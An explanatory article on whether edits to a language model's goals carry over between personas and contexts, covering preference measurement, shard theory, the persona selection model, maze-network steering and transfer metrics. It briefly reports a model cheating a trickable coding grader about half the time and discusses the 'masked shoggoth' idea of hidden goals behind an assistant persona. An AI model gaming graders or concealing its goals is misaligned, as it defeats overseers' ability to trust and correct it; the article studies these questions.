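# Do changes to a language model's goals carry over from one context to another?

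## What is a goal edit, and what does it mean for preferences to depend on context?

A goal edit is a deliberate change to what a language model prefers or pursues, made by altering its weights or activations. Developers use such edits when a finished model has tendencies they do not want, such as favouring one political side or agreeing too readily to harmful requests. But a single model can have different preferences in different contexts. It may choose one way when it answers as a helpful assistant and another way when a prompt asks it to play a villain, a mathematician or a particular politician. An edit that works in one context may not hold in others.

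"Preference" has a modest sense in this literature. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) use the word because models reliably pick certain tasks and outputs over others. They don't claim that a model feels anything when it does so.

### What a chat model receives and what it computes

A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained to hold conversations. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. Its input usually includes a system prompt, in which the company running the product gives general instructions, and the user's message, which contains the task. Either can also give the model a persona, which is a consistent character to play. Training can also build in a persona that appears without any prompt. When nobody asks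 for a persona, the model plays the default assistant, the helpful character that most users know.

The model receives all these parts as one sequence of tokens, and the borders between them are partly conventional. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, has no separate slot for a system prompt, so Gilg and colleagues put their persona instructions at the top of the user's message. "Context" means everything in the input, other than the choice itself, that can change what the model prefers: the persona, the instructions, the format of the question, the subject and the task.

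A model uses two sets of numbers to turn this input into an answer. The weights are billions of values fixed in training, and they stay the same across conversations. The activations are the values the model computes as it runs, so they change with the prompt. The model processes its input in a stack of layers, passing a long list of numbers for each token from one layer to the next. Each layer computes a result from that list and adds it to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. In Gemma 3 27B, the residual stream is 5,376 numbers long at every token. Most attempts to read or change a preference inside a model work on it.

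### Measuring preferences by repeated choices

A revealed preference is what a model picks when it has to choose between options, as opposed to what it says it likes. The standard way to measure it comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. Their prompt describes two states of the world, labelled A and B, asks which one the model would prefer, and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put each question ten times, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, and they swap the order of the options, because some models lean towards one letter. (They call the results "stated" preferences, since the outcomes are hypothetical. Gilg and colleagues, who had the model choose which of two tasks to complete, call theirs "revealed".)

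The number of questions grows quickly with the number of scenarios. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared 144 scenarios in every possible pairing, which made 10,296 pairs and, at ten queries per pair, 102,960 queries. Mazeika and colleagues avoid most such queries by choosing the next pairs from those that look closest in value and have had few comparisons so far.

From the answers researchers fit a utility for each option: a number, chosen so that the differences between the numbers predict the model's choices. The usual method is a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of an option as a quantity that wobbles from one asking to the next. The value of option A follows a normal distribution with mean μ<sub>A</sub> and variance σ<sub>A</sub>², and likewise for B. If the two vary independently, their difference is also normal, and the chance that the model chooses A is

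$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability.

A hypothetical model might have mean utilities of 0.8 for writing a wedding toast, 0.2 for repairing a spreadsheet formula and −1.0 for writing a scathing restaurant review, each with a variance of 0.5. Between the toast and the spreadsheet, the difference in means is 0.6, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1. Since Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, the model should pick the toast about 73 times out of 100.

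Fitting reverses this calculation, inferring the gaps between means from the model's choices. If the model picks the toast over the spreadsheet 73% of the time, the inferred gap is 0.6. If it picks the spreadsheet over the review 88% of the time, the gap is 1.2. These add up to a gap of 1.8 between the toast and the review, so the model should pick the toast over the review about 96% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no three means will fit all three results at those variances. How well the fitted numbers predict choices therefore tests whether the preferences are consistent with one another.

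Large models do fairly well by that test. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities for 23 models over 500 outcomes and found that accuracy rose with model size, while circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) fell below 1% in the largest models. But a good fit to a fixed list of options is weaker evidence of coherent preferences than it seems. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, with whatever made it attractive going from weak to strong. They compared every version with 30 other statements and checked whether the model ever chose the outcome less often as it improved. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed on 41.3% of these series without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The criterion is strict, since one small dip fails a whole series, but the result means that a model's choices can shift unexpectedly even when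 nobody has changed the persona or edited the model.

Utilities may also be poor predictors of a model's effort. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers obtained 28 utility fits that each predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. They then gave models a competitive task and told them that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their entry won. The outcomes came from the top or bottom of each model's own ranking. The researchers report a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

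### The objection from the format of the question

A more basic worry is that the format of the question partly creates the preference. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, valued human lives differently depending on the country. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked the same model to compare pairs of the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forced it to favor one country in each pair, GPT-4o again produced a ranking. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option in 100% of the comparisons, which left no ranking.

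Mazeika and colleagues do allow for a narrower form of indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They concluded that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always picking the same letter. Averaging over both orders turns those answers into an even split. But comparing the countries in both orders still produced a ranking, so the ranking wasn't just a tendency to pick one letter, and adding a neutral option still removed it.

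Other changes of format matter less. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Mazeika and colleagues found closely matching utilities across seven languages, altered punctuation and typing errors, different phrasings and option labels, and prompts full of unrelated software logs. These variants all kept the choice between two options. Khan and colleagues changed which answers were available, which seems to matter more.

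Their objection is strongest against absolute claims, such as the claim that a model values one nation's lives less than another's, and weaker against comparisons. If the same forced-choice test gives different results before and after an edit, the edit has changed something, though perhaps only how the model chooses when it would otherwise decline to choose. Khan and colleagues don't go as far as calling such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

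### One model, two rankings

A researcher now prompts the invented model to play a second character, a weary cynic who finds sentiment embarrassing and enjoys mocking pretension. The researcher asks the same pairwise questions, keeps the variances at 0.5, and fits new utilities.

| Task | Utility as default assistant | Utility as cynic |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding toast | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Spreadsheet formula | 0.2 | 0.1 |
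| Scathing review | −1.0 | 0.9 |

The default assistant picks the toast over the review about 96% of the time, while the cynic does so about 3% of the time. The weights are identical in both columns, so the persona prompt alone reversed the ranking. The correlation between the two sets of utilities is −0.96.

Real models show the same pattern less neatly. When Mazeika and colleagues prompted a model to answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B six personas and measured its choices over 6,000 tasks. The default assistant ranked harmful requests at the bottom. A mathematician persona ranked mathematics and physics problems at the top and a romantic comedy scene near the bottom. An evil persona's utilities correlated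 slightly negatively with the assistant's, at −0.15. The bland prompt "You are a helpful assistant" barely changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.975 with a run without it), so the content of a persona prompt shifts preferences more than its mere presence does. Researchers compare correlations and rankings because each fit has an arbitrary zero point and scale, so raw utilities from two contexts do not share a unit.

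### Wanting, obeying and reporting

A reversal like the cynic's can come about in several ways, and the choices in the table do not tell them apart.

The context may change the model's preferences. If so, the cynic's taste should also appear in choices the prompt doesn't mention, such as which of two films to review or which of two jokes to finish, and there should be some sign of it in the activations.

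The context may instead change only what the model is told to do. A prompt that reads "always choose the most negative task" would produce much the same right-hand column through obedience. To distinguish obedience from a change in preferences, researchers need options that the instruction doesn't address, or that it gives reasons both for and against. Gilg and colleagues wrote prompts such as "You love cheese; you find math tedious" and then offered a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't settle which consideration wins, so the model has to weigh them itself. They count their results on such prompts as evidence against simple obedience to the persona prompt, but grant that other kinds of instruction-following could still explain them.

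It is also possible that the model's preferences stay the same and only its report of them changes. Mazeika and colleagues remark that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's if someone asks it outright. On this reading, training has taught the model to answer "No preference", and the forced choices show a preference it still has. On Khan and colleagues' reading, the model has no stable preference, but their experiment does not show which reading is correct.

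How far a model's stated values diverge from its choices depends heavily on how both are measured. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with the values their choices favoured in written dilemmas. For Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.2 when both tests forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because weak preferences then dropped out of the ranking. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Adding each model's own stated ranking to its system prompt did not reliably bring its choices into line.

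If training changes only what a model says it prefers, the model will pass a questionnaire but make the same choices as before. The effect of training a model to obey a particular instruction may also disappear when that instruction is missing.

### Two ways to edit a goal

Goal edits fall into two families. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples or rewards, and so changes its weights. It comes in three main forms:

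- Supervised fine-tuning shows the model prompts together with the answers it should give, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. Mazeika and colleagues used it to pull a model's choices towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly.
- Preference-based training uses pairs of answers in which a judge has marked one as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The preferences in the name are the judge's, not the model's.
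- Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model that has learned to predict human judgements, so the method draws on preference data as well.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs, without changing the weights. If the activations at some layer are *h*, the model continues with *h* + *cv*, where *v* is the vector and *c* sets its strength and sign. The effect ends when the operator stops adding the vector. Researchers can get such a vector from a probe, a simple and usually linear model trained to predict some quantity from the activations. A linear probe for utility predicts utility as *w·x* + *b*, where *x* is the list of activations. Gilg and colleagues use the direction *w* as the preference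 vector to steer choices.

A prompt can change a preference as thoroughly as any training, as the cynic example shows. But it does so by changing the context, so it belongs to neither family.

### Why one successful test is not enough

The edit context is the context in which someone makes an edit, and the test contexts are those in which someone could check its effect. Transfer is the part of the edit's effect that appears in the test contexts, measured against the unedited model. The central question is how much transfer occurs and what it depends on.

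Suppose the developer of the invented model wants it to care less for scathing reviews and fine-tunes it as the default assistant until the utility of the review drops from −1.0 to −2.0. The default assistant now picks the spreadsheet task over the review about 99% of the time, up from 88%, so the edit worked in that context. Before the edit, the cynic picked the review over the spreadsheet task 79% of the time. That figure falls to about 42% if the full one-unit drop carries over to the cynic, and stays at 79% if none of it does. No number of tests on the default assistant can show which happened, because its results would be the same in both cases.

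How the edits work also does not show in advance whether they will carry over to other contexts. Fine-tuning changes weights that every persona shares, so an edit made in one context can affect others. But unless the developer adds examples from other contexts, the training does not reward or penalise what the model does there. A steering vector can be the same in every context, but the model adds it to different activations, so later layers may respond differently to the sum when the model is playing another persona.

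## What do shard theory and its rivals predict about how far an edit reaches?

How far an edit reaches depends partly on where a model's preferences come from. If a single set of preferences drives everything the model does, changing that set should affect its behavior in every context. Shard theory instead holds that a model picks up its preferences piecemeal, in the situations where training rewarded them, so a change may reach no further than those situations. Rival theories place the preferences in one utility function, in the characters the model plays, or in a common mechanism that judges options from whatever each character makes salient.

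### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how people acquire values, and they applied the same reasoning to neural networks trained by reinforcement. In their account, a reward strengthens the computations that were active when it arrived, making them more likely to run again in similar situations. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that forms in this way and becomes active only in certain contexts.

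One of Pope and Turner's examples is a "juice shard". When a child who has enjoyed juice before sees a pouch of it, the shard becomes active and raises the odds of plans that have led to juice in the past, which they call bidding for plans. When the child neither sees nor thinks of juice, the shard has little influence and other shards determine what the child does. *Shard Theory*, a reference page on the research programme, suggests that the shards of a large network could be intelligent enough to negotiate with one another. It says such negotiation might explain akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement) and how people's values change when they reflect on them.

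On this account, a trained system ends up with influences on its behavior that are tied to whatever was present when the rewards came, rather than a desire for reward itself or for exactly what its trainers rewarded. For example, a mouse that always found its cheese in one corner might come to seek the corner as well as the cheese.

### From reinforcement to a prediction about edits

Pope and Turner wrote about how values form, but their account also implies a prediction about edits. The context in which someone makes an edit activates some shards and not others. Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to how much that weight contributed to the output, so it mostly changes the computations that were active. The edit should therefore affect behavior in a test context only to the extent that the same computations are active there.

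The arithmetic is easy to follow for a single unit of a network. Its output is *y* = *w·x*, where *x* lists the activations it receives and *w* its weights. One training step changes each weight in proportion to the activation that the weight multiplies, so a weight whose input was zero stays as it was. The change in the unit's output in a test context, as a fraction of the change in the edit context, is then

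$$\frac{\Delta y_{\text{test}}}{\Delta y_{\text{edit}}} = \frac{x_{\text{edit}}\cdot x_{\text{test}}}{x_{\text{edit}}\cdot x_{\text{edit}}}$$

Suppose each of the unit's three inputs is a shard. The edit context activates the first two, giving (1, 1, 0), and the test context activates the last two, giving (0, 1, 1). The fraction is 1/2, so half of the edit carries over, all of it through the shared shard. If the contexts shared no shards, the fraction would be zero. The formula is exact only for one step on one linear unit. A real model has many layers, and training changes both the activations and the weights applied to them.

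Edits can still spread between contexts. A model has to understand the request and compare the options whether it plays a helpful assistant or a villain, and any shard used in both roles will carry an edit from one to the other. Activations in a language model are also rarely exactly zero, so most prompts overlap a little in what they activate. Training may widen the range of situations in which a shard becomes active. Shard theory therefore predicts that an edit will transfer more strongly between contexts that activate more of the same shards. An edit that reached every context would be compatible with the theory if the edited shard were active in all of them.

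Steering fits this derivation less well because it doesn't change the weights. Its reach should depend on whether the shards that respond to the added vector influence the model's behavior in the test context.

### One utility function behind every context

The notes to an interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023) contrast two pictures of a superhuman AI, "ruthless coherent utility optimization" and "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". In the first picture, a model has one utility function, and the context changes only how the model acts on it. An edit to that function should affect the model in every context, and in the same direction.

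The simplest form of this account has trouble explaining the persona results, because a single ranking behind all of a model's choices would not shift as much as Mazeika and colleagues found when they changed the politician in the prompt. A defender can reply that the model has a deeper goal that stays constant. That goal might be to play the requested character well, or it might be some aim of the model's own that it pursues whichever character it plays.

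*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses the more worrying version, popularly called the masked shoggoth after drawings of an alien creature wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the language model itself has goals and plays the helpful assistant only to achieve them. An edit to those goals would carry over to every context. If an edit changed only the mask, it would look just as good in tests on the default assistant but leave the goals unchanged.

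Marks and colleagues see little sign of such goals so far. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, the model continued the text as if the line were part of a programmer's notebook file, much as a model trained only to predict text would. They take this as evidence against the strong versions of the shoggoth view, since a model with goals of its own should also show them outside chat.

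### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues start from the idea that during pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, the model learns to simulate the people and fictional figures who appear in that text. Later training refines one of these characters, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. On this view, preferences belong to the character rather than to the model that simulates it. They don't claim the idea is new, and they list among its forerunners the work of the pseudonymous writer janus, who in 2022 described language models as simulators with no goals beyond those of the characters they simulate.

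On this account, the effect of a training example depends on what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, because training makes the Assistant more like that character. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's code is probably careless or malicious, so training on such answers should make the Assistant worse in general, and it does. If the prompt asks for flawed code, the same answer shows only that the character is obedient. When researchers added such requests to the training prompts, the broad harm did not appear.

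An edit should therefore carry over to many subjects, including ones the training never touched, as long as the model is playing the Assistant. The effect on other characters is less clear. On a strict reading they keep their preferences, because the training was evidence about the Assistant, not about them. But Marks and colleagues also report that models use the same internal representations for the Assistant as for other characters. Researchers have found single features for sarcasm or secrecy that are active when people in ordinary text show those traits, and adding these features to the activations brings out the same behaviour in the Assistant. An edit would affect every character who has the trait if it changed what such a feature does, but not if it changed only how much of the trait the model ascribes to the Assistant.

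A coin-flip test shows that training the Assistant has some effect on text outside the Assistant's own turns. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that offered two tasks, one for heads and one for tails, and stopped just before the result of the toss. In one version, heads meant a probability problem, a kind of task Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. When asked to continue the user's message, the model produced "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The tendency held across 50 variants that swapped the labels and used other tasks. The pre-trained model behind Sonnet 4.5 gave roughly even odds.

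So training on the Assistant's answers changed how the model predicted the user's turns. Marks and colleagues call one explanation "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes, perhaps in all the characters it plays. The model may also have learned to expect events to go the way the Assistant would like, or it may have adopted the Assistant's preferences. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. It is also a fairly easy test of how far the change reaches, because the Assistant is about to receive the task and no character with opposing preferences is present.

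Training might also change which character the model plays without changing the characters themselves. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice as a liar, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, Alice is unchanged, and anyone who gets the model to keep playing her will find that she still knows about the Olympics.

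### A shared evaluator

A common mechanism could produce the different preferences of different characters. On this account, one part of the model, the evaluator, scores the options for every persona, and the persona affects what goes into the scoring. The assistant and the villain both favour whatever scores highly, but a request to hurt someone is represented to the evaluator as something to avoid when the model plays the assistant and as something to enjoy when it plays the villain.

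An edit to the evaluator should then reach every persona, because they all use it. Its effects may differ between personas, since the inputs differ. Experiments that read or steer preferences in several personas could test whether real models contain such an evaluator.

### A toy model

The invented model from the previous examples, with its default assistant and its cynic, can show exactly how the predictions differ. All the numbers are made up for illustration. The variances are still 0.5, so the difference between two options' utilities directly gives the chance of choosing one over the other.

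In version (a), the utility of an option in context *c* is a shared term plus a local one:

$$u_c = s + l_c$$

The scathing review has a shared term of −0.05 and local terms of −0.95 for the assistant and 0.95 for the cynic. Adding the shared term to each local term gives the earlier utilities of −1.0 and 0.9. The spreadsheet task keeps its utilities of 0.2 and 0.1.

In version (b), a shared readout *w* applies to features that depend on the context:

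$$u_c = w\cdot f_c$$

Each task is scored on two features, how well it suits the character and how useful it is to the user, and both features start with a weight of 1. The review's suitability is −1.0 for the assistant and 0.9 for the cynic, and its usefulness is 0 for both. The spreadsheet's suitability is 0 for the assistant and −0.1 for the cynic, and its usefulness is 0.2 for both. The utilities are the same as in (a).

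The developer can make the earlier edit, which lowered the review's utility for the assistant by one unit, in several ways.

| Edit | Assistant picks spreadsheet over review | Cynic picks review over spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 79% |
| (a) Lower the review's shared term by 1 | 99% | 42% |
| (a) Lower the assistant's local term for the review by 1 | 99% | 79% |
| (b) Raise the weight on suitability from 1 to 2 | 99% | 96% |
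| (b) Subtract 1 from the review's suitability, by steering | 99% | 42% |

All four edits look the same in the edit context. Lowering the shared term reduces the review's utility by one unit for both characters, while lowering the local term reduces it only for the assistant. Raising the weight in (b) also affects the cynic, but in the opposite direction from the assistant. It strengthens the preference for suitable tasks, which raises the review's utility for the cynic from 0.9 to 1.8.

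An ordinary training step can produce that reversal. In (b), the step changes the weights along the review's features as the assistant sees them, which are (−1.0, 0), so lowering the review's utility by one unit means raising the weight on suitability by one. Steering instead subtracts a fixed amount from the review's features, which changes its utility by the same amount for every persona, as long as the readout is linear. The subtraction has to apply to the review alone, because a shift common to both options would cancel out. If preferences have the structure of (b), a steering vector could therefore carry over between two personas while fine-tuning made their preferences diverge.

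We can't tell which structure a model has from its choices alone. In (a), adding 0.5 to the shared term and subtracting 0.5 from each local term would leave every choice unchanged. The unedited model's choices also don't distinguish (a) from (b), so to tell them apart we have to edit the model and then test it in another context.

Each account matches a different version of the toy model. A single utility function matches (a) with no local terms, and the strict reading of the persona selection model gives each character its own local term. In shard theory, some contexts share terms that others don't. If the overlap carried half of the edit to the cynic, as in the example with three shards, the cynic would pick the review about 62% of the time.

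### The maze experiments

Turner's team first tried to find and edit shards in a network much simpler than a language model. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to move a mouse through mazes. The network received a reward when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which in training was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

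Mini and colleagues tried to predict whether the mouse would head for the cheese or the corner in about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split at some square. They used three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese improved the predictions even after the number of steps was taken into account. That is odd for an agent that only wants to reach cheese quickly, since a mouse can't walk through walls. The researchers concluded that the network had several goals and that the surroundings determined which one it pursued.

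They then looked for the cheese goal inside the network. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. In eleven of these channels, the high values were wherever the cheese was. When they replaced the activations in those channels with ones from another maze, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% if the cheese was in the same place.

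Setting one of the 32,768 activations to +5.5 was often enough to draw the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. The effect weakened with distance from the path to the top-right corner, so the edit worked best where the mouse already tended to go. Changing all eleven channels worked slightly better. In 13-by-13 mazes, a score for how readily the mouse took the direct path to the target rose from 0.647 to 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better still, which suggests that the network had other ways of tracking cheese that the team hadn't found.

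Another edit tests transfer more directly. The researchers recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector throughout the maze made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that a vector from one maze usually had no effect in another. It did work when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and often when it was close by.

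Grietzer proposed that the vector made the network blind to cheese at one spot. That would also explain why adding the vector had no effect, since the network could already see the cheese. The explanation doesn't fully fit, because in some mazes the edited network behaved differently from one that had no cheese to see. If the explanation is right, though, the edit failed to transfer because it carried information about a location, and the failure is only weak evidence about whether the two mazes involved separate goals. Similarly, a steering vector taken from one persona could fail in another because it recorded something particular to the first prompt.

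A reader of the post made a related objection that channel 55, which the team had used for its single-activation edit, might hold the network's belief about where the cheese is rather than a motivation to seek it. Turner replied that a motivation has to consist of simpler parts that are not motivations. He counted anything that attracts the mouse to a place, and follows the cheese when there is some, as part of the cheese-seeking motivation. That usage is reasonable, but it doesn't separate changing the readout from changing its inputs, which is the distinction that matters in the toy model. The maze results fit a shared evaluator with altered inputs about as well as they fit shards.

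Mini and colleagues concluded from the experiments that the network's goals were redundant and distributed, and could be partly controlled by intervening inside it. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later follow-up with several kinds of target, found no specialised channel for each kind. The network picked its target by marking regions of the maze with strongly negative activations. So even in a small maze-solving network, a goal may not have its own component that can be edited separately.

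### Is shard theory precise enough to test?

Readers of the original essays asked what would prove shard theory wrong. Some asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether neurons can move between shards, and pointed out that such questions need a mathematical definition, which the essays did not give. Others thought that most of the theory's true claims were already familiar from neuroscience and from work on minds with several parts. One sympathetic summary recommended judging each of the theory's claims separately.

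Its defenders answered that the theory does rule things out. Nobody can invent a shard to explain an arbitrary action, because a shard has to come from past reinforcement and become active in situations like those where the reinforcement happened. In the maze study, according to Turner and colleagues, shard theory led them to expect the effect of straight-line distance before they looked for it. They also expected the mouse to choose the cheese less often when the fork was further from the corner. They reported finding the opposite in the full analysis and could not explain it, so the theory was definite enough to make at least one wrong prediction.

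The criticism is stronger for edits. If researchers decide that two contexts share a shard only after seeing an edit carry over, the theory can explain any result. It becomes testable if they measure the overlap beforehand, for instance by comparing activations in the two contexts, and use it to predict how much of the edit will transfer.

Several results would help to separate the accounts:

- An edit that shifts choices by about the same amount in every persona would favour a single utility function, or at least a large shared term.
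- If transfer rises with an overlap in activations that researchers measured before the edit, shard theory gains support.
- The persona selection model predicts strong transfer across unrelated subjects and a sharp drop when the model plays a different character.
- An edit that moves two personas in opposite directions would point to a shared evaluator with persona-dependent inputs. Shard theory has trouble with this result, since a shard that is active in both contexts should push the same way in both.
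- Researchers could compare training examples that activate nearly the same computations but imply different things about the character. Only the persona selection model predicts a large difference in reach. The experiments that added a request for flawed code come close, but the added words change the activations too, so both theories can explain them.
- Training on statements about a character, with no examples of its behaviour, is another useful case. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment from 2023 in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." Told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German. The persona selection model predicts this, while an account based on rewarded behaviour gives no obvious reason to expect it.

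## How is transfer measured, and what can be mistaken for it?

To test whether an edit carries over, researchers make it separately in several contexts and test each edited model in all of them. The results form a grid, with edit contexts as rows and test contexts as columns. The diagonal shows how well each edit worked in its own context, and the other cells show how the edited models behaved in the other contexts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, 2026) built such grids from tests of 120 fine-tuned models. For one behaviour, they trained models on answers that always mentioned goblins, varying only the system prompt, and recorded how often each model mentioned goblins under every prompt.

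In the invented example below, a developer trains a model to choose writing a poem over writing a summary, once with the model as the default assistant, once as a playful tutor and once as an accountant. Each cell in the grid gives how often the model picks the poem.

| | Tested as assistant | Tested as tutor | Tested as accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Edited as assistant | 90% | 60% | 30% |
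| Edited as tutor | 40% | 95% | 25% |
| Edited as accountant | 15% | 55% | 85% |

### Narrowness and transfer

Zhao and colleagues summarise each row by its narrowness, which is the behaviour's rate in the edit context minus its mean rate in the test contexts:

$$\text{narrowness} = r_{\text{edit}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

Here *r*<sub>edit</sub> is the edited model's rate in the edit context, and *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>n</sub> are its rates in the *n* test contexts. The average leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour, because a model may comply with those without any edit. Before any fine-tuning, the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B accepted 76.1% of harmful requests when it was prompted to accept every request.

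For the model edited as the assistant, narrowness is 90 − (60 + 30)/2 = 45 points. The mean test rate of 45% is half the rate in the edit context, so half the behaviour seems to have carried over. But the tutor picked the poem half the time before the edit. The gains over the unedited model are 80 points for the assistant, 10 for the tutor and 20 for the accountant, which gives

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{(10 + 20)/2}{80} = \frac{15}{80} \approx 19\%$$

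Ranking edits by narrowness can even put them in the wrong order. The edit made as the tutor has the highest narrowness in the grid, at 62.5 points. It raised the tutor's rate by 45 points, the assistant's by 30 and the accountant's by 15, so on average half of the tutor's increase transferred to the other two roles, a larger share than for either of the other edits.

The formula gives the wrong result here because it leaves out the unedited rates. This hardly matters for goblins, which the trained models in one set of runs mentioned in only 0.4% of answers under other prompts, so the unedited rate must have been close to zero. The omission could matter more for sycophancy, since a model may sometimes confirm a user's wrong answer without being trained to.

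Low narrowness can also mean either that the behaviour spread to other contexts or that it hardly appeared at all. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on coding problems with a grader that it could trick. The model cheated in about 50% of its answers, both under the training prompt and on average across three other prompts. When they added a penalty to the training, the rates were 0.2% and 0%. Narrowness is close to zero in both cases, so it needs to be read alongside the rates.

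### Prediction, control and content

Researchers also fill grids with the accuracy of probes or the effects of steering vectors. The word "transfer" then covers three different findings:

- Transfer of prediction means that a probe trained in one context still predicts the model's preferences in another.
- Transfer of control means that adding the same steering vector still moves the model's choices in the new context.
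- Transfer of preference content means that the same change in what the model prefers, such as a weaker taste for scathing reviews, appears in the new context.

A developer who edits a goal needs the content to transfer. Evidence about probes or steering is relevant, but it doesn't settle the matter.

A probe can predict choices from information that the model doesn't use to make them. Gilg and colleagues' probes predicted utilities with a correlation of 0.946 on Qwen 3.5 122B and 0.874 on Gemma 3 27B. Yet steering along the probes' directions shifted the probability of choosing a task by 0.94 on Gemma but only 0.06 on Qwen, where the test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks.

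Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a similar split in the smaller Gemma 3 4B. They identified a direction in its activations that distinguished gains and losses still on paper from settled ones, a difference that affects how much risk people take. The direction also separated the two cases in new prompts. But steering the model along it left the median wager unchanged at every steering strength, and the mean wager rose slightly whether they added or subtracted the vector.

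In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma 2 9B. They broke the model's activations into simpler components, called features, and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. They could not tell from the probe's weights alone which features the model relied on.

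Control, in turn, doesn't establish that the content has transferred. In their choice experiments, Gilg and colleagues add the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtract it from those of the other, and the model tends to pick the task that received the addition. Since the researchers decide which task that is, a large effect in a new persona shows that they can push its choices either way, but not that the persona now ranks tasks differently when no vector is added or subtracted.

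Their open-ended prompts show the difference more directly. Under the evil persona, adding the vector raised a judge model's rating of how evil the answers were from 3.14 to 4.9. The default assistant's rating stayed at 1.02, near the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength, although steering changed how willing it was to take on tasks. The same vector affected both personas, but in different ways. A trained edit, such as the greater weight on suitability in the toy model, could do the same.

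### Similar preferences and limited room to change

Two contexts may share preferences before any edit. A probe trained on the default assistant will then do well on another persona even if it only reproduces the assistant's ranking. Gilg and colleagues therefore used the correlation between the two personas' utilities as a baseline for each probe's accuracy. Probes beat this baseline in all 42 pairings of seven personas. For example, the assistant probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's utilities, against a baseline of −0.15, but this accounts for only about 6% of the variation in those utilities.

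Choosing test personas that differ from the start also helps. Gilg and colleagues measured the preferences of fifteen candidate personas on 500 tasks, grouped the personas by similarity and drew from different groups. In the final set, no two personas' utilities correlated above 0.51. The corresponding control for an edit is subtracting the unedited model's rate in each context.

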